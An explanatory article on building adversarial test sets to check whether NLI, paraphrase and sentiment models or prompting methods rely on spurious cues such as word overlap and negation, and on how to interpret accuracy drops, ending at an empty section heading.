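# Testing whether prompting methods rely on spurious correlations: adversarial test sets and how to read accuracy drops

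## Spurious cues, distribution shift and prompting methods

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. For example, the premise "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" does not entail the hypothesis "The actor encouraged the lawyer", because the lawyer did the encouraging. But every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, so a language model that answers "entailment" whenever the words match will get this pair wrong. If the hypothesis is instead "The lawyer encouraged the actor", the same model will be right, and its answer won't reveal that it only matched words.

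The actor may also have encouraged the lawyer, so people can disagree over whether the first pair is a contradiction or neutral. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) faced this problem with sentences of the same form in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* and avoided it by using only two labels, entailment and non-entailment.

Researchers test whether a model relies on word matching by comparing its accuracy on ordinary data with its accuracy on data where word matching leads to wrong answers. They first did this with classifiers trained for a single task. Much of the work now concerns prompting methods, which are ways of writing the input text, or prompt, so that a general-purpose model does a task without further training.

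### Cues and shifts

A spurious cue is a feature of the input, such as word overlap, that correlates with a label in some data but does not determine it. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding such cues in text classifiers, has a language model propose surface patterns that recur across examples but are not logically necessary for the task. Each proposal must include a short expression that a computer can evaluate as true or false on any input. This requirement is also useful when people propose cues, because without a definite test it is hard to say which items contain a cue.

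Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in the large NLI datasets. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, report that workers who needed an entailed sentence tended to delete words from the premise. The overlap cue therefore predicts entailment in those datasets because of how the workers wrote, perhaps under time pressure and piece rates, and not because of what entailment is.

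An item is cue-aligned if following the cue gives the right answer ("The lawyer encouraged the actor") and cue-opposed if following it gives a wrong one ("The actor encouraged the lawyer"). The original set is the ordinary test data, also called in-distribution data. The adversarial set is test data that someone, not necessarily an attacker, has built or selected so that the cue misleads or stops helping.

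Moving from the original set to the adversarial set is a distribution shift, meaning that the test data differs from the data a method was adapted to or usually receives. Du and colleagues write the condition for a classifier as P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y), where X is the input and Y the label. Many shifts that don't involve any cue also satisfy this inequality, such as new vocabulary or longer sentences.

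*In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) gives a tighter definition for tasks where a sound rule, s, competes with a spurious one, p. Both rules give the correct output on every item in the original set, but only s does in the shifted set. A model that follows p alone scores 100% on the original set and 0% on the shifted one, while a model that follows s scores 100% on both. Real models usually score somewhere in between, which causes most of the difficulty in interpreting the results.

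### Why correlation and effect come apart

In *Causal Prompting*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) draw the problem as a graph with three variables, where an arrow means "directly influences". X is the prompt, A is the model's answer, and U is unobserved. They trace U to the text used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and to the instruction data used to train it afterwards.

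```
      U
    ↙   ↘
   X  →  A
```

U is a confounder, a variable that influences both the prompt X and the answer A. The observed association between prompts and answers therefore combines the effect of X on A with the association created by U, and it can differ a lot from the effect alone. If U makes certain prompts and certain answers common, they will occur together even where changing the prompt would not change the answer.

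In NLI data, word overlap can predict the correct label even if changing the overlap would not change the label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crowd workers are asked to write a hypothesis that follows from the premise for half the pairs, and one that does not for the other half. Suppose also that they use only words from the premise, which we call full overlap, in 80% of the entailed hypotheses and 20% of the others. Then 80% of the pairs with full overlap are entailments. If an editor now rewrites every pair to have full overlap while keeping its label, entailments make up 50% of the full-overlap pairs, the same as their share of the original dataset.

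In symbols, the correlation and the effect are

P(A | X) = Σᵤ P(A | X, u) P(u | X)

P(A | do(X)) = Σᵤ P(A | X, u) P(u)

where do(X) means that someone sets X from outside instead of observing it. Only the last factor differs. In the first line, seeing overlap is evidence about which instruction the worker had. In the second it is no evidence, because the editor put the overlap there.

The arrow from U to X needs careful interpretation when A is a model's answer, because the tester chooses the prompt, X, and can see the effect of changing it by running the model again. For a trained model, it seems best to locate the confounding in the training text, where the model learns an association that it then applies to any prompt. Zhang and colleagues use front-door adjustment, which works through the model's written reasoning, to try to remove this association without measuring U.

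### Four ways to prompt for one item

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 and sorted prompting methods by how many demonstrations, or solved examples, they place before the question. Zero-shot prompting uses none, while few-shot prompting, also called in-context learning, uses some, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3. Two later methods change how the model reaches its answer.

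| Method | Prompt for the actor and the lawyer |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer. Is it definitely true that the actor encouraged the lawyer? Answer yes or no." |
| Few-shot | "The judge was thanked by the doctor. Is it definitely true that the doctor thanked the judge? Yes. The actor was encouraged by the lawyer. Is it definitely true that the actor encouraged the lawyer?" |
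| Chain-of-thought | "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer. Is it definitely true that the actor encouraged the lawyer? Let's think step by step." |
| Self-consistency | "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer. Is it definitely true that the actor encouraged the lawyer? Let's think step by step." (sent many times, keeping the most common answer) |

Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out reasoning steps before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) did this with demonstrations that included the reasoning, so the example about the judge would read "The doctor did the thanking and the judge received it, so yes." *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) showed that the phrase "Let's think step by step" could replace the demonstrations.

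Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 chains of thought per question, with some randomness in the choice of words, and took a majority vote over the final answers. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning agree on an answer more often than faulty ones do. The method worked well on arithmetic. Voting reduces the effect of random variation between chains, but a spurious cue can push many of them towards the same wrong answer. If each chain has a 60% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to a yes/no question, a vote over 40 chains is wrong about 90% of the time (breaking ties by a coin flip), so voting would lower accuracy from 40% to about 10%.

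A poor zero-shot score may also partly reflect unfamiliarity with the task format rather than poor inference. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that had only been pretrained. Their zero-shot accuracy was poor on four of the five NLI benchmarks, but a single demonstration raised it significantly.

### Three sources of error

A prompted model that says the actor encouraged the lawyer may have learned to link word overlap with "yes" during training. Song, Li and colleagues (2024) call this an instinctive shortcut in their survey, *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*. In one of their examples, a model has to label the relation between two names in a text. It may label Bill Gates the founder of Microsoft even when the sentence says only that he went to a Microsoft building, and nothing in the prompt taught it to use that label for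 that sentence.

The model may instead have picked up the cue from the demonstrations, which Song and colleagues call an acquired shortcut. The few-shot prompt in the table could cause this because its one example has full overlap and the answer "Yes". *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a cleaner case, built from questions about whether a bet was a good decision. In all ten demonstrations, the good bets won and the bad bets lost. The test question then described a bet that won despite having a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of gaining $5. Although every demonstration was labeled correctly, many of the larger models of the time scored below chance, apparently because they judged the bet by its outcome. GPT-4 did well. Small models, which could use neither the sound rule nor the spurious one, answered roughly at random.

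A distractor is added material that should not change the answer. Unlike a spurious cue, it is not associated with any label. For example, a model may fail on an item it would otherwise get right if "The judge owned two dogs and left early" is added before the premise, even though mentions of dogs don't correlate with either "yes" or "no" in its training or in the prompt. Song and colleagues cite work in which unrelated text at the start of a sentence lowered accuracy. McKenzie and colleagues use "distractor" differently, for an easier task that resembles the real one, such as answering "A beagle is a type of what?" when the question says "is *not* a type of".

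These sources of error call for different checks. If the model learned the cue from the demonstrations, removing them or rebalancing their labels should reduce the errors. If the cue comes from an association learned in training, the errors should persist after that change and still favour one label. Errors caused by a distractor should disappear when the distractor is removed, and there is no particular reason for them to favour "yes". These sources overlap in practice. Song and colleagues suspect that an association from training makes it easier for a model to pick up the matching cue from demonstrations, in which case rebalancing would fix only part of the problem.

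### From fine-tuned classifiers to prompted models

Researchers first studied reliance on spurious cues in fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning updates a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, on labelled examples of one task, usually thousands or more. McCoy and colleagues examined four models trained on MNLI, a large crowdsourced NLI dataset. Because they had the training set, they could count the examples that supported the overlap cue (2,158) and those that contradicted it (261). Of the 261, 133 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could learn them as a separate pattern and keep the overlap rule. On HANS, their adversarial test set, the models almost always got cue-aligned items right but mostly scored below 10% on cue-opposed items, where guessing would give 50%.

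Brown and colleagues argued for prompting partly because a large model fine-tuned on narrow data can exploit spurious correlations in that data. A zero-shot prompt supplies no such data, though they noted that the model could still exploit correlations found broadly across its pretraining text.

Later results support both the argument and the exception. Du and colleagues describe an experiment on RoBERTa-large, a model with 355 million parameters. It was fairly robust to the overlap cue when prompted zero-shot, but came to rely on the cue as researchers fine-tuned it on more labelled pairs. This comes close to showing directly that the fine-tuning data caused the problem. But prompted models can still rely on the cue. Mueller and colleagues found that GPT-4, given eight demonstrations from MNLI, scored 97% on cue-aligned HANS items and 64% on cue-opposed ones. Most of the ten models they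 tested did better on cue-aligned items, though two older GPT versions showed the reverse.

In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) measured 91% accuracy on MNLI and 82% on HANS for GPT-4o, prompted zero-shot, against 84% and 52% for a fine-tuned BERT, an older and much smaller model. The gap between the two test sets was 9 points for GPT-4o and 32 for BERT. Both gaps probably look smaller than they should, because MNLI has three labels and HANS has two, so guessing alone would score higher on HANS. Size still matters among prompted models, as *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports only 52.3% on HANS for Gemma 3 1B, a small model prompted with demonstrations. An overall score so close to 50% could come from always following the cue or from guessing.

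Prompting also lets a tester swap the demonstrations without changing the model's weights, run the same model again and attribute a systematic difference in the results to the swap. With fine-tuning, the same experiment requires training another model. However, a tester who uses prompting can't see most of the training data. Mueller and colleagues had no public account of what the GPT models had trained on, so they could not rule out that it included some of their test sentences.

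Madaan and colleagues got around this by training two models of their own, each on two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and searching the training text for eight-token runs that also occurred in the test items. For HANS, they found almost none, and no sign that leaked items had raised the scores. This is reassuring about copying, at least for that training text. But the search cannot be used to measure how often word overlap between premise and hypothesis goes with entailment in the training text, as McCoy and colleagues did for MNLI.

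## Constructing adversarial test sets

Researchers usually build an adversarial set in five steps:

1. Name the cue precisely enough that a person or a program can tell whether an item contains it.
2. Show that the cue predicts a label in ordinary data.
3. Choose a way to produce items on which the cue misleads or stops helping.
4. Fix the correct label of each new item.
5. Check the finished items, by asking people or by applying rules.

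For example, negation words such as "not" often appear in contradicted hypotheses. A researcher could add "and green is not red" to a hypothesis that the premise entails. The premise still entails the longer hypothesis, because green is never red, but a model that relies on the word "not" may now predict "contradiction". The researcher would then ask people to label a sample of the new pairs to check whether they still answer "entailment". Steps 2 and 5 are easy to skip, and some published sets omit one of them.

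### Showing that the cue predicts the label

Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, measured word overlap and negation in three training sets. Besides MNLI, they used Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where the task is to decide whether two questions are paraphrases, and FEVER, where the task is to decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. They measured word overlap as the number of distinct words that appear in both sentences, divided by the number that appear in either. For negation, they counted second sentences (the hypothesis, second question or claim) that contain "not", "no", "doesn't", "don't", "never" or "any".

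| | MNLI | QQP | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap: entailed, paraphrased or supported pairs | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Average overlap: all other pairs | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Negation word: contradicted, non-paraphrase or refuted pairs | 31.5% | 6.2% | 16.4% |
| Negation word: all other pairs | 10.4% | 4.0% | 1.2% |

The lower two rows give the probability of the cue given the label. What matters to a model that follows the cue is the reverse, the probability of the label given the cue. Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, call this the cue's predictivity and write it as

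ρ(s) = P(Y = y_s | S = s)

where S = s means that the cue is present and y_s is the label that goes with it. About a third of MNLI pairs are contradictions, so the predictivity of a negation word there is roughly (0.315 × 1/3) / (0.315 × 1/3 + 0.104 × 2/3), or 60%. Guessing "contradiction" without looking would be right 33% of the time. In QQP negation words are only slightly more common under one label than the other, so there is little point in building a negation test for paraphrases.

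### Writing items from templates

McCoy and colleagues built HANS around three versions of the overlap cue. In this table, each version is a special case of the one above it, and the premise doesn't entail the hypothesis in any of the examples.

| Cue | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: the premise contains every word of the hypothesis | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
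| Subsequence: the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise | The judges heard the actors resigned. | The judges heard the actors. |
| Constituent: the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. |

In MNLI, more training examples support the overlap cue than contradict it. The ratio is even higher for the narrower versions of the cue. For the subsequence cue, 1,274 examples support it and 72 contradict it, and for the constituent cue, 1,004 support it and 58 contradict it.

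HANS consists of sentence pairs made from templates, such as "The [noun] near the [noun] [verb]", with the slots filled from a word list. For each of three cues, there are five templates where following the cue gives the right answer and five where it gives a wrong one. Each template produces 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000. The template determines the label, so nobody has to label the pairs one by one.

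Templates also let the builder rule out other ways of reaching the answer. If the premise is "The student read the book" and the hypothesis is "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis because books can't read, without using word order. McCoy and colleagues therefore chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order. Pairs such as "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" and "The doctor believed the lawyer" would also be an unfair test if the model had only seen "believed" in training with a noun as its object, so they used only verbs that occurred at least 50 times in MNLI in each relevant construction.

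Building a test set from templates limits its variety. HANS has only thirty templates, so its average score for a cue depends on which ones its builders chose. Among the lexical overlap items, for example, BERT got 39% right when the premise joined two nouns with "and" (premise "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", hypothesis "The actor saw the doctor"), but 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object.

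### Adding text that should not change the answer

An editor can instead start from existing items and insert a cue. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, did this for part of their Shortcut Suite, a collection of six NLI test sets. They took 3,000 MNLI pairs, balanced across the labels, and added one of six phrases containing a negation to the end of each hypothesis. Their argument that the label survives is short. Let q be a sentence and s a statement that is always true, which logicians write as ⊤. Then

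q ∧ s ≡ q ∧ ⊤ ≡ q

so "q and s" has the same logical relations to other sentences as q alone. They state this for a premise, but it holds equally for a hypothesis.

Adding s to a hypothesis is only sure to preserve an "entailment" label if s is always true. "Green is not red" and "no square is a circle" seem safe. But "nothing comes from nothing" is a disputed philosophical thesis, and "history never change" is ungrammatical and hardly a tautology. A premise about hotel prices may entail a hypothesis about hotel prices, but it doesn't entail that hypothesis plus a claim about history, so the correct label would change from "entailment" to "neutral". Each phrase should be added to about 170 of the 1,000 or so entailed pairs, so each doubtful phrase puts 5 or 6% of all labels in question.

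The inserted negation word also conflicts with the correct label in only some items. When the premise already contradicts the hypothesis, the word is a cue for the correct label and may raise accuracy. The overall score mixes the two effects, so it is better to report accuracy separately for each label.

Yuan and colleagues also built a position set, by inserting phrases such as "and red is red" five times in a row at various places, and a style set, by having a style-transfer model rewrite the premises in biblical English ("Thou and thy friends are not welcome here"). Repeated truisms and biblical English have no obvious link to any NLI label, though Yuan and colleagues call both shortcuts. In the terms used here, the truisms are distractors and the biblical premises are a distribution shift without a cue. A low score on either set suggests that a model is fragile but can't show that it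 follows a cue. The logical argument for keeping the original labels also doesn't apply to the style set. Those labels are right only where the rewriting model preserved the meaning, so someone has to read the output to check them.

Even a logically harmless insertion can affect how people read an item. Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021) link several of the insertions in *TextFlint*, their toolkit with 80 kinds of automatic edit, to the philosopher H. Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, including the maxim that speakers should say only what is relevant. A reader who assumes that everything in an item is relevant may look for a point in an irrelevant sentence.

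A distractor added to a mathematics problem must leave the correct answer unchanged. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) introduced GSM-NoOp, a set of grade-school problems with added statements that look relevant but don't affect the answer ("no-op" is short for "no operation"). For example, a problem might read: "A baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and 9 in the afternoon. Three of the afternoon loaves were slightly smaller than usual. How many loaves did the baker sell?" The answer is 21, but a model that uses every number may subtract 3. If the added sentence instead said that three customers had returned their loaves, a sensible person might answer 18, so the sentence would no longer be a distractor.

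### Reversing the label or the competing evidence

In aspect-based sentiment analysis, a model judges the sentiment towards one named thing in a review, called the target. The sentiment of the rest of the review is a useful cue, because people who like the burgers often like the fries too. Gui and colleagues offer three edits that make the sentiment towards the target differ from the sentiment of the rest. In the table, the target is the burgers. The AddDiff review is invented, and the other examples are theirs.

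| Edit | Review | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| None | Tasty burgers, and crispy fries | Positive |
| ReverseTarget | Terrible burgers, but crispy fries | Negative |
| ReverseNonTarget | Tasty burgers, but soggy fries | Positive |
| AddDiff | Tasty burgers and crispy fries, but rude staff and a dirty floor | Positive |

It helps to use ReverseTarget and ReverseNonTarget together. When a review's original label is positive, a model that always predicts "positive" passes ReverseNonTarget but fails ReverseTarget. A model that changes its answer after any edit passes ReverseTarget but fails ReverseNonTarget.

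Across ten older models trained on restaurant reviews, average accuracy fell from 87% to 31% under ReverseTarget, from 88% to 68% under ReverseNonTarget and from 87% to 67% under AddDiff. The larger drop under ReverseTarget may reflect a general bias towards "positive" rather than a particular difficulty in finding the target's own sentiment words. Reviews in this dataset are mostly positive, so ReverseTarget produces mostly negative labels, and a model with that bias would lose accuracy even if it ignored opinions about everything other than the target.

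The same problem is worse for two of TextFlint's NLI edits. NumWord replaces a number with a different number, and SwapAnt replaces a keyword with its antonym. Judging from how the edits work, rather than from a count of the labels, nearly all of the resulting items are probably labeled "contradiction". If the premise entails that three men are waiting, changing the hypothesis to "five men" will usually produce a contradiction. If the premise is only that three men are in a station, the hypothesis "Three men are waiting for a train" is neutral, and "Five men are waiting for a train" may be neutral too, since there could be other people in the station. A program can't easily distinguish these cases, so without a human reader it can fairly safely assign only the label "contradiction", and only when the original pair is entailed. Gui and colleagues also describe the low SwapAnt scores as a difficulty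 with contradictions expressed by antonyms.

On a set with a single label, accuracy is the rate at which the model gives that label. Always answering "contradiction" would score 100%, and a model that prefers "neutral" when unsure would do badly whether or not it relied on a cue. This makes it hard to interpret the drops that Gui and colleagues measured for eight fine-tuned models, from 86% to 51% on NumWord and from 89% to 65% on SwapAnt. Anyone who uses these sets should count the labels first. If nearly all are contradictions, accuracy should be compared with accuracy on unedited contradictions rather than on the same items before the edit, when they had other labels. The SwapAnt set also seems small, since the reported accuracies all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 255, which would give each score a standard error of about 3 points.

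NumWord's number changes also don't always produce a contradiction under strict logic. One TextFlint example changes "He has 3 sisters" to "He has 2 sisters". Most people would call these contradictory, but someone with three sisters does have two.

### Pairing claims and scrambling words

Schuster and colleagues (2019) found that models could score well on FEVER while ignoring the evidence, by reading only the claim. The negation words in the table above are one reason, since they appear in 16.4% of refuted claims and 1.2% of the others. Schuster and colleagues could have tried to edit out every telltale word, but for their Symmetric FEVER set they made all such words useless at once. For each claim and its evidence, as Zhang and colleagues describe the method in their work on causal prompting, they created a second pair with the same relation but a contrary fact. Crossing the two pairs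 gives four items, as in this invented example:

| | Evidence: it opened in March 1932 | Evidence: it opened in March 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: "The bridge opened in 1932" | Supports | Refutes |
| Claim: "The bridge opened in 1940" | Refutes | Supports |

Each claim appears once with each label. A model that reads only the claim must give the same answer both times, so it scores exactly 50% whichever words it uses, and nobody has to list the cues in advance. This design doesn't rule out cues that depend on both the claim and the evidence. In the example, the claim and the supporting evidence share a year, so a model that counts matching words would get all four items right.

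*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) addresses reliance on word matching by changing word order. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but describe different trips. Quora Question Pairs (QQP) has few such examples, since only about 1,000 of its 400,000 pairs have exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases.

A program generated more sentence pairs. It labelled each word by its grammatical type, marked the names of people, places and organisations, and refilled each position with a word or name of the same type from the same sentence. A language model then picked the most natural result. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" became "Can a good person become bad?" About 3% of candidates survived the filters. People then corrected or rejected awkward sentences, and five raters judged whether each remaining pair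 was a paraphrase.

Swapping words usually changes a sentence's meaning. The raters called 67% of the swapped Quora pairs and 88% of the swapped Wikipedia pairs non-paraphrases. On a test set made only of swapped pairs, a model could therefore score well by always answering "not a paraphrase". To balance the Wikipedia set, Zhang, Baldridge and He added pairs made by back-translation, in which one program translated a sentence into German and another translated it back into English. These pairs were paraphrases 95% of the time.

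The builders also paired swapped sentences with back-translations of the same original. If the swap had changed the meaning and the back-translation had not, the new pair was a non-paraphrase with slightly different wording. Without these pairs, mixing the two sources might have created a new cue, because swapped pairs have identical words and back-translated pairs often don't. In the finished set, 44% of the Wikipedia pairs are paraphrases, which is close to balanced.

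The Quora part of PAWS has no back-translations, and only 31% of its pairs are paraphrases. In its best-known result, BERT fine-tuned on QQP scored over 90% on QQP but 33% on this part. Always answering "paraphrase" would score about 31%, so BERT performed almost exactly as the overlap cue predicts.

### Having people write items against a model

The test sets described so far each start from a cue that someone has thought of. In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie et al., 2020), the writers chose how to fool the model. For the paper's dataset, ANLI, each writer received a passage and a target label, and tried to write a hypothesis that a current model would get wrong. When the model got it wrong, other people checked that the label was correct. The writers worked against a BERT model in the first round and RoBERTa models in the second and third.

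Building a test set from items that a model gets wrong can expose weaknesses that nobody had named. But a low score doesn't show which cue, if any, misled the model, since an item may also be hard because it needs arithmetic or background knowledge. The selection also lowers the scores of models like those used to build the set. In the experiments for *UNMASK*, a BERT model scored 22.9% on the first round and 28.4% on the second, while a RoBERTa model trained by the same method scored 31.8% and 27.4%. Each scored lowest on a round that people had written against a model of its own family. All four scores are below the 33% expected from guessing, which makes sense because the builders kept the items that such models got wrong.

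### Selecting items instead of changing them

You can also build an adversarial set without writing or editing anything, by keeping some ordinary items and dropping others. Lamb and colleagues varied predictivity across several test sets to see how a model behaves as the cue becomes less reliable, and subsampling is a simple way to do this. Suppose 1,000 items contain the cue, which gives the right label on 600 and a wrong one on 400. Keeping all 600 cue-aligned items and 67 of the cue-opposed ones gives a predictivity of 90%. Keeping all 400 cue-opposed items and 44 of the cue-aligned ones gives 10%. With three equally common labels, a predictivity of 33% makes the cue uninformative.

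If the prompt stays the same, the model's answer to each item doesn't depend on which other items are in the set. Expected accuracy is therefore just a weighted average:

accuracy = ρ × (accuracy on cue-aligned items) + (1 − ρ) × (accuracy on cue-opposed items)

A model that scores 95% on cue-aligned items and 65% on cue-opposed items would score 92% overall if 90% of the test items were cue-aligned, and 68% if only 10% were. The test builder can make this drop larger or smaller by changing the share of cue-aligned items, so the two separate accuracies are more informative than the drop.

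Subsampled items are as natural as the original data, but there may be too few of them, and they may introduce a second cue. For example, the 261 MNLI training pairs that contradict the overlap cue would make a poor test set because many have a negation in the premise but not the hypothesis, which a model could use as a cue instead.

A common mistake is to select test examples by the cue and ignore the label. Gui and colleagues found that eight models averaged 88% on MNLI pairs with negation and 85% on pairs with questions, and concluded that the models handled negation better than questions. But if around 60% of the pairs with negation are contradictions, as estimated above, models that link "not" with "contradiction" would also do well on this subset.

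### Proposing and verifying cues automatically

UNMASK uses language models for most of these steps. One model proposes the cues from training examples without seeing their labels. A program then runs each cue's expression on 5,000 examples and tests whether the pattern occurs with a label more often than chance would explain. It repeats the test on held-out examples, which removes many coincidences.

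A pattern can predict a label in the data without influencing the model under test, so UNMASK next checks the model itself:

1. It finds items where the cue is present but the correct label is a different one, and checks whether the model gives the cue's label unusually often.
2. GPT-4o makes a small edit that removes the cue while trying to preserve the relation between premise and hypothesis.
3. The program runs the expression again to confirm that the cue has gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the relation has survived. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.
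4. The program compares the probability that the tested model gives to the cue's label before and after the edit. If it falls by enough, and consistently enough, the cue counts as one that the model uses.

On MNLI, the method found ten patterns, including several kinds of word overlap and negation in the hypothesis. BERT used nine and RoBERTa used six. Neither used the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although the odds of one label were ten times higher when it was present. This is good evidence that a strong correlation in the data isn't enough to show that a model relies on it.

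The method's main weakness is that GPT-4o can't remove "never" from a sentence without changing anything else, so part of the change in probability may come from those other changes. When an item contains several cues, GPT-4o removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each. The method also misses cues that are hard to express as a rule, such as topic or tone. The tests used fine-tuned classifiers. Someone testing a prompted model could apply the same edits, but would have to read off the probabilities of the answer words or estimate them by asking the model repeatedly.

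### Checking the finished items

The most damaging fault is a wrong label, because it causes correct answers to be marked wrong. If 6% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 94%, and 6 points of its accuracy drop come from the labels rather than from any cue. The 6% figure matches an audit of UNMASK's edits, in which 94 out of 100 had kept their original label.

PAWS shows how much human checking can matter. It includes a larger version without human labels, in which every swapped pair counts as a non-paraphrase. According to the PAWS raters, that rule is wrong for 12% of swapped Wikipedia pairs and would be wrong for 33% of swapped Quora pairs. The human-checked version includes only pairs on which at least four of the five raters agreed. This threshold excluded pairs such as a question about why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music and the same question with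 the centuries reversed, which three raters called different questions and two did not.

Checking fluency doesn't replace checking labels, because a fluent pair can still have the wrong label. Gui and colleagues had three people rate samples from each TextFlint edit from 1 to 5 for plausibility and for grammar, but the raters didn't judge the labels. The ratings are still useful for finding unnatural text. For instance, joining unrelated sentences lowered the plausibility rating from 4.14 to 3.54 but barely changed the grammar rating.

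Difficulty is harder to control. McCoy and colleagues gave part of HANS to 95 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, who got 76% right. Workers from the same marketplace had scored 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, so HANS is harder for people too, and some drop in a model's accuracy would be expected even without any cue. What separates the models from the people is the pattern of errors. The workers scored 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on the others, while the fine-tuned models made nearly all their errors on the others. (Three linguists scored 97%, which suggests that the labels themselves are sound.)

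When a test set is made by inserting phrases that contain a cue, its builder can estimate how much difficulty the insertion itself adds by using a control phrase of about the same length, in the same place, without the cue. For example, "and green is green" could be the control for "and green is not red". If accuracy falls equally with both phrases, the negation word is probably not causing the drop.

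A model that learns from a skewed set can also learn the skew. McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT on MNLI plus items like those in HANS, but withheld passive premises that entailed their hypotheses. Many of the remaining passive premises did not entail theirs. BERT then scored 0% on the withheld type, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means "non-entailment". The same could happen to a prompted model whose demonstrations come from a skewed adversarial set.

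## Measuring the drop from original to adversarial data

When Zhang and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 with a few demonstrations, its accuracy fell from 74.3% on ordinary NLI items to 31.2% on adversarial ones, a drop of 43 points. With chain-of-thought prompting, it fell from 74.1% to 52.3%, a drop of 22 points, so writing out the reasoning seems to have cut the drop by about half. Other measures of the drop can rank methods differently, and the comparison is fair only if the test items are the only difference between the two runs.

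### The study and its scores

Zhang and colleagues tested three models from 2023 and 2024 on three tasks: judging the sentiment towards a target in laptop reviews, NLI, and checking claims against evidence. The adversarial reviews and NLI items came from TextFlint's automatic edits, and the adversarial claims came from Symmetric FEVER. The researchers mainly tested a new prompting method, but they also covered few-shot prompting, chain-of-thought prompting with demonstrations, and self-consistency with 40 votes. Each cell below gives the percent accuracy on original items, then on adversarial items. The column headings give the numbers of items in the same order.

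| Model and method | Sentiment (638; 1,239) | NLI (810; 754) | Claims (500; 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B, few-shot | 71.6 → 34.7 | 36.4 → 19.4 | 72.0 → 49.3 |
| LLaMA2 7B, chain-of-thought | 66.1 → 40.4 | 29.5 → 25.5 | 76.6 → 66.8 |
| LLaMA2 7B, self-consistency | 75.2 → 42.6 | 36.9 → 30.0 | 77.8 → 69.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B, few-shot | 75.7 → 70.3 | 76.3 → 50.3 | 90.0 → 76.0 |
| LLaMA3 8B, chain-of-thought | 77.3 → 68.6 | 74.8 → 54.8 | 91.4 → 77.0 |
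| LLaMA3 8B, self-consistency | 80.6 → 73.5 | 76.2 → 57.2 | 93.4 → 79.1 |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 75.2 → 66.2 | 74.3 → 31.2 | 88.2 → 68.9 |
| GPT-3.5, chain-of-thought | 70.7 → 63.2 | 74.1 → 52.3 | 89.6 → 76.2 |
| GPT-3.5, self-consistency | 79.9 → 71.8 | 76.9 → 56.1 | 91.0 → 78.6 |

Accuracy was lower on the adversarial set than on the original set in all 27 comparisons. The study's main results table doesn't show these drops because it pools the two sets. For GPT-3.5 with few-shot prompting on NLI, the table lists 53.5%, which is the average of 74.3% on the original set and 31.2% on the adversarial set, weighted by the number of items.

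### Absolute and relative drop

The absolute drop is the difference between the two accuracies, in percentage points:

D = A_orig − A_adv

The drop doesn't show how accurate a method was to begin with. On LLaMA3's sentiment items, self-consistency has a larger drop than few-shot prompting (7.0 points against 5.4), but it is more accurate on both sets, so it is the better choice on accuracy for either kind of data. Chain-of-thought prompting has the largest drop of the three, 8.7 points. Compared with few-shot prompting, it got ten more original reviews right and 21 fewer adversarial ones.

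The absolute drop also averages over different edits, which in the adversarial NLI set are adding a meaningless sentence to the premise, changing a number, and replacing a word with its antonym. If a third of the items had an added sentence and GPT-3.5 still got 74% of those right with few-shot prompting, it would have got only about 10% of the other items right.

The relative drop divides by the original accuracy:

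R = D / A_orig

Absolute and relative drops can rank models differently. With few-shot prompting on NLI, LLaMA3 lost 26 points and LLaMA2 lost 17, but LLaMA3 lost 34% of its original score and LLaMA2 lost 47%. Writers should state which drop they mean, since both can be written with a percent sign. Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, report an average performance drop of 2.75% across 32 models after rewording questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. A model that starts at 60% would fall to 57.25% if that drop is absolute and to 58.35% if it is relative.

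### Accuracy above chance

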